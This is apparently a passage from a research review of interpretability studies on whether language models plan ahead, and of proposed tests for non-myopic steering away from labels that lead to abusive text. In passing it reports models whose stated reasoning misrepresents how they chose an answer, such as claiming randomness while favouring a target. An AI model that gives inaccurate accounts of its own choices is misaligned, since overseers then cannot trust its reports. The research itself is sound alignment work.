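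Nainani and colleagues tried the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both of their criteria for planning. Features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last step, when cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". The couplet still rhymes and makes sense, so a good rhyme doesn't prove that a model planned it.

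### Where the rhyme is stored

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about rhymes than Hanna and Ameisen did. They added vectors for different rhymes at the end of the first line and found both forward and backward planning in all their models, though it was weaker in the small ones. To test backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In one example, the remaining text was "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model still tends to write "trick" without seeing the first line, the words before the gap must favour that rhyme. Every model produced the rhyme more often than chance. The rate was nearly as high when the second line had been written with a vector for a new rhyme added.

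In their test of backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen kept the new rhyme active while the model filled the gap, so it could find a rhyming word whatever came before. This may have hidden a small benefit from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed all information about the rhyme except what the preceding words carried, which makes their test more sensitive, but it may also detect effects other than planning for a sound. Words like "night", "light" and "bright" share a theme, so a vector for their rhyme could make the whole line about light, which would favour "light" at the end even if the model had never planned for it.

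Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where models keep information about a rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In ordinary text, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, the probes predicted the coming rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break much better than such a guess, and the signal was strongest in the largest model of each family.

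Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the hidden states at one position from the second prompt into the first. If the model then rhymes with "fear", it must be using the information at that position. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when they copied the hidden states at every layer.

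| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. The other models, including the smaller ones not in the table, either kept relying on the last word of the first line or were too small to rhyme reliably. Each figure comes from 100 completions and only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 67% and 2% is too large for that to matter.

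In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this to five attention heads, the units that determine which earlier positions a layer reads. But the move isn't complete. When Maar and colleagues prevented the same model from attending to just the last word or just the line break, it could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme, and it failed only when they blocked both.

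These results also show the limits of probes. A probe can read the rhyme from Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the line break, but replacing all the activations there has almost no effect on how the model rhymes. The line break may contain a copy of information about the line's last word that the model doesn't use later.

### Model, size or method?

Researchers disagree partly because they define forward planning differently. Maar and colleagues count it as planning when an intervention at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. But that word determines the rhyme. Replacing the internal representation of "fright" with that of "fear" in effect gives the model a different first line, so even a model that improvised its rhyme at the last moment would switch. Ma and Rui find the same behaviour but describe it as relying on the rhyme word and don't call it a planning site.

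Ma and Rui also measured only the last word of the second line. Their results don't show whether the model chose the earlier words to prepare for the rhyme, so they can't contradict the finding that models do prepare. A model could look back at "fright" throughout the line and still choose words that lead up to "night".

Other differences come from the models themselves. Information at the line break has a strong effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma-3-27B and, according to Maar and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B. It has almost none in Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly eight times the size of Gemma 2 9B. Planning generally gets stronger with size within a model family, but size can't be the whole explanation. Something in the architecture or the training data must also matter, and Ma and Rui leave open what it is.

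Models also vary in what they plan. The Haiku features represented particular words, such as "rabbit". The open models mostly represented a sound, leaving the choice of word until later. This makes it harder to build the line towards its ending, because the line could still end in any word with that sound.

Studies don't always define planning the same way. Nainani and colleagues require a change to some token between the next one and the planned one. When a model is about to write "an accountant", there is no token between the next one, "an", and the planned word. Read literally, their criterion would exclude Hanna and Ameisen's clearest case of planning, although Nainani and colleagues say it works at any distance. Their negative result on rhymes also comes from one couplet and one small model, so it doesn't show how often Gemma-2-2B plans in poems generally.

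Whether language models plan therefore depends on how much planning we mean. There is good evidence that they prepare the word just before a noun, and moderate evidence that they prepare a few words before a rhyme. For planning a whole line, the best evidence comes from one closed model and some striking examples. None of these experiments covers the largest current models, and planning tends to increase with size, so the weak results for Qwen-3 may not hold for larger models.

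### Planning inside a model doesn't reveal far-sighted training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so any planning inside it must come from that training. There is less causal evidence of planning in base models than in fine-tuned ones, but Maar and colleagues and Nainani and colleagues both found some. If their findings hold up, a planning feature in a finished model doesn't show that its developers trained it with a reward for whole completions.

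The article task shows why next-token training would produce such a feature. A model that knows only how common the two articles are in Hanna and Ameisen's examples would give "an" a probability of 23%, and its average loss on the article would be about 0.54. A model that first works out the noun can bring this loss close to zero. Because the entire improvement comes from predicting the article itself, training would reward it even if no gradient from later losses reached that position. The feature for "accountant" therefore doesn't have to be a case of pre-caching.

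People writing couplets also often choose the middle of a line with its ending in mind, so the middle contains clues about the rhyme to come. A model that can guess the rhyme will better predict the words in the middle. The rhyme stored at the line break is a better candidate for pre-caching, since it may do little to help predict the first word of the next line. Nobody has tested whether a strictly myopic model would store it there.

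Choosing "an" for "accountant" also doesn't show that a model gives up accuracy now for a benefit later. Anticipating the noun makes the article easier to predict, as in gwern's "orangutan" example. None of the researchers compared the model's probability for "an" with how often "an" really follows such descriptions, which they would need to do to find a sacrifice in accuracy. Their results suggest there wasn't one, because as the Qwen-3 models grew, their recall for "an" rose while their recall for "a" stayed high.

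The features don't reveal a purpose either. In Qwen-3, the planning feature for "accountant" appears to be the model's ordinary representation of accountants, which is active wherever the subject comes up. The "green" feature in Haiku was also active on the word "green" in many kinds of text. A planning feature can show which later word the model predicts and how that prediction changes the words before it, but not whether the model values reaching that word.

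Reinforcement learning may still strengthen planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that under teacher forcing, a model that wrongly predicts "a" doesn't have to continue from it. A model that trains on its own output does, and may then be unable to use the noun it would otherwise have produced. Such training therefore adds a second incentive to choose the right article. Comparisons between base and fine-tuned models only partly fit this idea. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning after fine-tuning, but the Qwen-3 base models were better at choosing "an". These comparisons also treat everything after pretraining as one step, so they can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of further next-token training on better examples.

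## Tests that could separate the explanations

Murphy and Kinniment designed a second experiment because the first couldn't distinguish association from foresight. The new experiment varies how likely the abusive text is to follow its label, but keeps the text itself in the prompt.

### Label alone, or label and text

The follow-up compares two sets of prompts. In the first, which Murphy and Kinniment call indifferent to repetition, the letter alone would be a reasonable full answer, as in most of the original prompts. In the second, the wording implies that the model will also write out the option. In their example, a fair coin flip determines what the speaker has to say. Tails means option A, which is abuse, and heads means option B, a greeting. The prompt stops just after the words "comes up".

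They planned many variations of both kinds of prompt, with controls in which both options were toxic or both were helpful. They would also let the models write longer answers to check whether the option's text actually followed. If a model steered harder when the prompt implied repetition, they would call it non-myopic. If it steered equally in both sets of prompts, they would conclude that the steering was probably myopic. In a comment under the post, Murphy wrote that non-myopia was the best explanation he could think of for a model that avoided "A" only when it would then have to write the abuse.

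In December 2022 they wrote that this experiment was under way. The post still listed it as "in progress" in July 2026, and an April 2026 copy of Murphy's list of posts on the forum LessWrong includes no report of results.

Stronger steering on the repetition prompts would count against the simplest association, in which a label loses probability whenever it appears beside abuse, regardless of how the answer will continue. It wouldn't show that far-sighted training caused the steering, because filtered fine-tuning also predicts stronger steering on those prompts. Suppose a model writes out the option in 10% of its answers to the other prompts and 90% of its answers to the repetition prompts. By the earlier formulas, filtering gives the helpful label log-odds of 0.1 and 2.3, and a whole-completion reward with a KL penalty gives 0.1 and 1.9. To produce this rise, a model trained on the filtered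 data only has to learn that labels beside abuse are rarer when the prompt contains a word like "say".

Equal steering would be ambiguous too, because a whole-completion reward can also teach a model the simple association rule.

In the coin example, the next token after "comes up" is "heads" or "tails", so the model has to connect the side of the coin with a letter and the letter with the abuse. A model that relies on association might steer less here only because the chain is longer. A bias towards heads could also skew the result. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that every model leaned this way in tests with 50 wordings of a coin flip. Fine-tuned models leaned slightly less, and larger models did no better than small ones. In Murphy and Kinniment's example, heads leads to the greeting, so this bias would look like steering, and it would appear only in the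 repetition set.

Swapping the sides of the coin would cancel the bias, but researchers would have to do this for every pair of labels and every model. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred "sun" to "moon", Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred "moon", and Qwen 3 mostly preferred whichever word came first. Using numbers as labels would not solve the problem, because fine-tuned models in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* avoided the first, last and round numbers in a range.

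A cleaner version would keep the original prompt and change one sentence, which would ask for either the letter alone or the letter followed by a copy of the answer. Both sets would then have the same labels, the same abuse and the same distance between the labels and the abuse.

Many current models also reason in text before they answer. Such a model has usually settled on an option before it reaches "Answer:", so the probabilities of the two letters only reflect that decision. Its reasoning isn't a reliable guide to why it chose that option. Betley and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a tool that returned the time to a millionth of a second, a good source of random digits. The model used the tool every time, but its "random" picks still had a correlation of 0.53 with its ratings of the activities, because it often chose a rule for reading the digits after it had seen them. An inability to produce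 randomness therefore doesn't fully explain the bias in that experiment. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that most models that claimed to have answered at random had favoured a particular target, although they identified those claims with a rough keyword search.

### Training copies of one model in different ways

Researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model on the same prompts, using a different kind of training for each copy, and then measure steering on new prompts. This would test how training leads to steering, which can't be learned by varying the prompts given to a finished model. The table shows the predicted result of each kind of training if, in the base model's answers, toxic text follows "A" 90% of the time and never follows "B".

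| Training | Predicted log-odds of "B" over "A" |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by people who pick the label with a coin and never write abuse | 0 |
| Filtered samples | 2.3 |
| Filtered samples, strictly myopic | 2.3, if the model can still link labels with their text |
| Reward for each token by itself | 0 |
| Whole-completion reward with a penalty of 3β for toxic text | 1.9 |

If the copy trained on balanced demonstrations still leaned towards "B", the lean would have to come from the base model, since nothing in the new data favours either label. The copy with a reward for each token is harder to set up than it looks, because the reward is immediate only if the scorer judges "A" without any hint of what came next.

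Filtering and whole-completion reward lead to similar predictions because filtered fine-tuning approximates a policy-gradient update, as *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) points out. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) extends the comparison to GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If answers are either right or wrong and every token in an answer gets equal credit, GRPO's update is close to next-token training with positive weights on right answers and negative weights on wrong ones.

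Training methods with similar formulas can still produce different models. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran the nearest published equivalent of this comparison, using number puzzles instead of option labels. Each puzzle applied several steps to a range of whole numbers to reach a single answer, which a program could check. Both methods started from the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. For filtered fine-tuning, the model wrote 192 answers to each of 100 training puzzles and was trained on the correct ones. GRPO used the same puzzles, checking program and total number of sampled answers (19,200). Chaudhry tuned the settings only for filtered fine-tuning, in 27 trial runs, so poor settings are unlikely to explain its weaker results.

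With puzzles of mixed difficulty, the GRPO models solved 78.8% of the test puzzles on average and the filtered models 69.6%, compared with 67.3% for the base model. On a selected set of 73 training puzzles, GRPO led filtering by 10.9 percentage points. Filtering in three rounds, each with some samples from the latest version of the model, reduced that lead by 3.2 points, or about 30%.

Chaudhry measured accuracy, so these results don't show which method would steer more. Unlike filtering, GRPO made 300 updates to the model that wrote its samples and learned from wrong answers as well as right ones. Either difference could make a copy trained with GRPO steer harder than a filtered copy, even if the finished model doesn't look ahead.

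Two of Chaudhry's control runs are worth copying. GRPO with a random reward lowered accuracy to 47.7%. GRPO with a reward for stating a clear final answer, right or wrong, raised the average accuracy of sampled answers from 42.5% to 60.3%. These were single runs, but they suggest that reinforcement learning can change a model substantially for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. A steering experiment should therefore include a copy trained with a reward that ignores toxicity, since training could make the model's outputs less random in general and so amplify a slight existing tendency. The choice of algorithm may also matter. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes Q-learning as a promising way to get answers that are both accurate and diverse.

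Researchers could learn more from these copies by forcing each answer to begin with "A" and letting the model continue. In the example, a model that fits the filtered data perfectly chooses "A" 9% of the time and writes only clean text after it. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can reach the same 9% with very different text to follow. Let p be the probability of "A" and q the probability of toxic text after it, each controlled by its own two logits. With small policy-gradient steps, p and q change together in such a way that F(p) − F(q) stays constant, where

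F(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) ) + 1 / (1 − x)

At the start, F(0.5) is 2.0 and F(0.9) is 12.2, a difference of −10.2. When p has fallen to 0.09, F(p) is −1.2, so F(q) must be 9.0 to keep the difference the same, and q is about 0.86. The two models avoid "A" equally often, but after a forced "A", one never writes toxic text and the other writes it 86% of the time.

Real models would differ less sharply because they use the same parameters for both choices, filtered fine-tuning rarely fits its data perfectly, and a KL penalty lowers the 86% considerably.

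Researchers would have to pretrain a small model from scratch with strictly myopic training, alongside an ordinary one, because fine-tuning starts from a base model that may already have learned to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues had this problem with their Pythia models.

A whole-completion reward can change the label even when gradients from later positions are blocked, because the reward directly multiplies the label's own part of the update. Researchers could therefore do four training runs, pairing full and blocked gradients with both a whole-completion reward and a score that ignores later tokens. If the strictly myopic models, trained with blocked gradients and the score that ignores later tokens, leaned as much as the others, pre-caching wouldn't be necessary for steering.

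### Comparing predictions with known frequencies

For models trained only on next-token prediction, Murphy and Kinniment suggested looking at rare tokens that lead to very predictable text, such as "~!@" in their thought experiment. They gave the chance of "~!@" after "this" as 0.1%, but one case in 10,000 is 0.01%.

A model that raised this chance to 50% would add about 0.69 to its average loss on the token after "this", as in the earlier calculation. When "~!@" does come next, the model's loss would be 8.5 lower, but this happens too rarely to make a difference. On text that the model writes itself, the incentive would be far larger. The GPT-2 model that Wu and colleagues trained had an average loss of 3.28 per token, so replacing 50 tokens of English with 50 easily predicted a's could reduce the total loss by up to 164.

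Small departures from the true frequencies would be much harder to interpret. If a model gave "~!@" a 0.02% chance, twice the true figure, its average loss would rise by only about 0.00003. Training might never correct such a small error, so the error wouldn't be evidence about the model's aims.

A better test would use many rare tokens in matched pairs. Researchers could write an artificial set of training texts in which both tokens of a pair are equally common, but one leads to repetitive text and the other to varied text. They would train a model on it from scratch and calculate for each token

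ln( model's probability / true frequency )

Next-token training should give both groups the same average, while a preference for predictable text would give a higher average for the tokens that lead to repetition. Networks often misjudge rare tokens, but this would affect both members of a pair. Building the texts also avoids the difficulty, raised by Murphy and Kinniment, of thoroughly analyzing an enormous amount of text to find suitable tokens in a real training set.

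The main confound is learning speed. A repetitive passage changes the parameters differently from a varied one, so the model might learn its opening token faster or slower. More training should shrink a difference caused by learning speed, while a real preference for predictable text should persist.

The same comparison works for filtered fine-tuning if researchers use the frequencies in the filtered data. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which has no fixed text from which to calculate a true frequency. Nobody appears to have published a version of the test for a language model.

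### Varying how likely and how distant the bad text is

The follow-up experiment compares two levels of risk. With more levels, researchers could fit a curve, and the explanations predict curves of different shapes. Write *t* again for the chance that toxic text follows "A" in the base model's answers. The predicted log-odds of "B" over "A" are

filtered samples: −ln( 1 − *t* )

whole-completion reward: −ln( 1 − *t* + *t* × exp( −c / β ) )

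where c is the penalty for a toxic answer and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The table uses c = 3β.

| *t* | Filtered samples | Whole-completion reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 1.93 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 2.83 |

After filtering, the lean grows without limit as *t* approaches 1. With a whole-completion reward, it cannot exceed c / β, which is 3 here. The simplest association rule predicts that the lean will not change with *t*, because the same abuse appears next to the label at every value of *t*.

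The curves separate only when toxic text is nearly certain and the penalty is moderate. With c = 10β, the predicted value at *t* = 0.99 is 4.60 for the reward, practically the same as for filtering. Researchers who didn't know the penalty would struggle to tell which method produced a finished model.

Setting the risk with a prompt instruction, such as "copy out the answer with a probability of 50%", probably wouldn't work. In *Failure to Mix*, most models asked to give one of two answers at a requested rate jumped from nearly always giving one answer to nearly always giving the other as that rate rose. A curve measured this way would have a step unrelated to myopia. Varying the risk during fine-tuning would be safer, for instance with several families of prompts in which toxic text follows the label at different rates.

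Researchers should also plot the lean against how often each finished model writes abuse after a forced "A". The lean should vary with this rate if the model looks ahead at its own text. If the model has only learned how common the labels were, the lean should instead follow the rate of abuse in the original samples, even if the model no longer writes any.

A second test could measure how the lean changes with distance, by putting 10, 20 or 50 harmless tokens between the label and the toxic text. Distance would make no difference if the lean came from filtering or from a whole-completion reward without discounting. With a discount of 0.9 per token, the share of the penalty that reaches the label falls from 35% after 10 tokens to 12% after 20 and 0.5% after 50. If the model works out its next few words in advance, the lean would disappear once the toxic text was further ahead than the words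 it had worked out.

The relevant distance for association is the one in the prompt between the label and the text it belongs to, so researchers would need to vary this distance separately.

A lean that weakens with distance could still mislead researchers. In a long answer, the model is more likely to change course before it reaches the insult, which lowers *t*. Long answers also add random variation to a whole-completion reward, so the label may take more training to change. Researchers would have to measure how often the toxic text appeared at each distance and check that longer training didn't restore the lean.

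### Removing the representation of the later text

All of these tests rely on what the model outputs. To find out whether a model uses a representation of the coming text when it chooses a label, researchers could adapt the method that Hanna and Ameisen used for "an accountant". They would look for features at "Answer:" that represent the later text. If the model uses these features to choose the label, setting them to zero should remove the lean towards "B", and multiplying them by five should strengthen it. Making the same changes to random features would provide a baseline.

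This test would not separate the explanations on the original prompts, because the abuse already appears in their text. Features for abuse will be active whether the model is anticipating it or merely associating it with a letter. Removing those features would probably remove the lean in both cases.

The prompt therefore must not contain the later text. Researchers could fine-tune a model on two sets of prompts in which "A" leads to different unwanted text, such as insults about cooking in one set and insults about football in the other. If a feature for cooking insults is active before the label, and removing it both restores "A" and changes what the model writes after a forced "A", then the feature meets the two conditions for planning. If the model still leans away from "A" after every such feature is removed, it has more likely learned that "A" is rare after certain prompts.

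For the article task, Hanna and Ameisen calculated how much of the influence on the output passed through planning features. This share was higher when models correctly chose "an" than when they failed, but it was never large, probably because most of the calculation concerned the need for an article of some kind. With labels, most of the calculation will likewise concern the need for a letter, so researchers should study the difference between the two letters' logits and ignore whatever raises both.

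The other precaution is to check whether the label itself changes, because an intervention may work only halfway. When Hanna and Ameisen pushed models towards a planned word, the word often appeared, but the models seldom wrote "a" or "an" first. An intervention here may similarly change the later insult but not the label, which would be evidence of forward planning only.

A negative result would be weak evidence, since feature-finding tools miss part of what a network computes. Even a positive result would show only how the model chooses, not which training led it to choose that way.

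Murphy and Kinniment hoped to find an internal signature of non-myopia in models that steer non-myopically, then look for it in other models. This requires some models whose steering researchers already understand. The matched copies could provide them, because their developers would know exactly what each copy had learned from.

No published study seems to have run any of these tests on option labels. Existing experiments on planning features concern articles, verbs, rhymes and short programs, where the model hasn't been trained to avoid the later word.

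### Leaving nothing to imitate

A model might avoid abuse because it is predicting a polite writer, and people have written a lot of polite text. Using an invented language, as suggested for the prisoner's dilemma test, would remove most of the polite text the model could draw on.

Researchers could make up a small vocabulary and grammar, train a model from scratch on text in that language, and arbitrarily declare certain strings bad. Before fine-tuning, the model should choose evenly between a label that leads to a bad string and one that doesn't. They would then fine-tune it by filtering or rewarding its answers according to the rule. Any resulting preference between the labels would have to come from fine-tuning, because no writer in the data had avoided the bad strings. The data in Wu and colleagues' artificial task with sines also contained no human planning, so the pre-caching they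 found can't be an imitation of it.

This design rules out imitation only if the model has never seen human text, and such a model will be small and may not behave like a commercial one. A large pretrained model could still be imitating people. If the prompt explains in English that certain invented words are insults, the model can predict how a polite person would respond. If fine-tuning teaches it which words are bad, it might still connect them with real insults and extend a habit of avoiding those to the invented words.

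Researchers could check for this by training a second copy with the rule reversed, so that the bad strings become good. If the second copy learned only from the ratings, its lean should reverse too. If both copies leaned the same way, the invented words probably weren't neutral to begin with.

### What each explanation predicts

Some columns of the table describe what a finished model calculates and others describe how developers trained it, so a result can fit two columns. "Looking ahead" here means the model anticipates its own text and avoids a label because of what it anticipates. "Depends" means the prediction varies with the calculation the model learned.

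| Test | Association | Imitating polite writers | Filtered fine-tuning | Whole-completion reward | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt implies repeating the option | Same lean | Larger lean | Larger lean | Larger lean | Larger lean |
| Matched copies that should lean | Any that learn to link labels with bad text | Those trained on people's own choices | Filtered, including strictly myopic | Whole-completion reward | Depends |
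| Probability of "A" against its frequency in the training text | Equal | Equal | Equal | No fixed text to compare | Lower |
| Text after a forced "A" | Depends | Depends | Mostly clean | Often toxic | Toxic |
| Toxic text becomes more likely | No change | Larger lean | Lean grows without limit | Lean grows up to a limit | Lean follows the model's own text |
| Toxic text comes later in the answer | No change | Depends | No change | No change without discounting | Lean fades |
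| Label stands further from its text in the prompt | Lean fades | Depends | Depends | Depends | Little change |
| Researchers remove the representation of the later text | Lean stays | Depends | Depends | Depends | Lean disappears |
| Invented language with arbitrary ratings | Lean after training | No lean | Lean after training | Lean after training | Lean after training |
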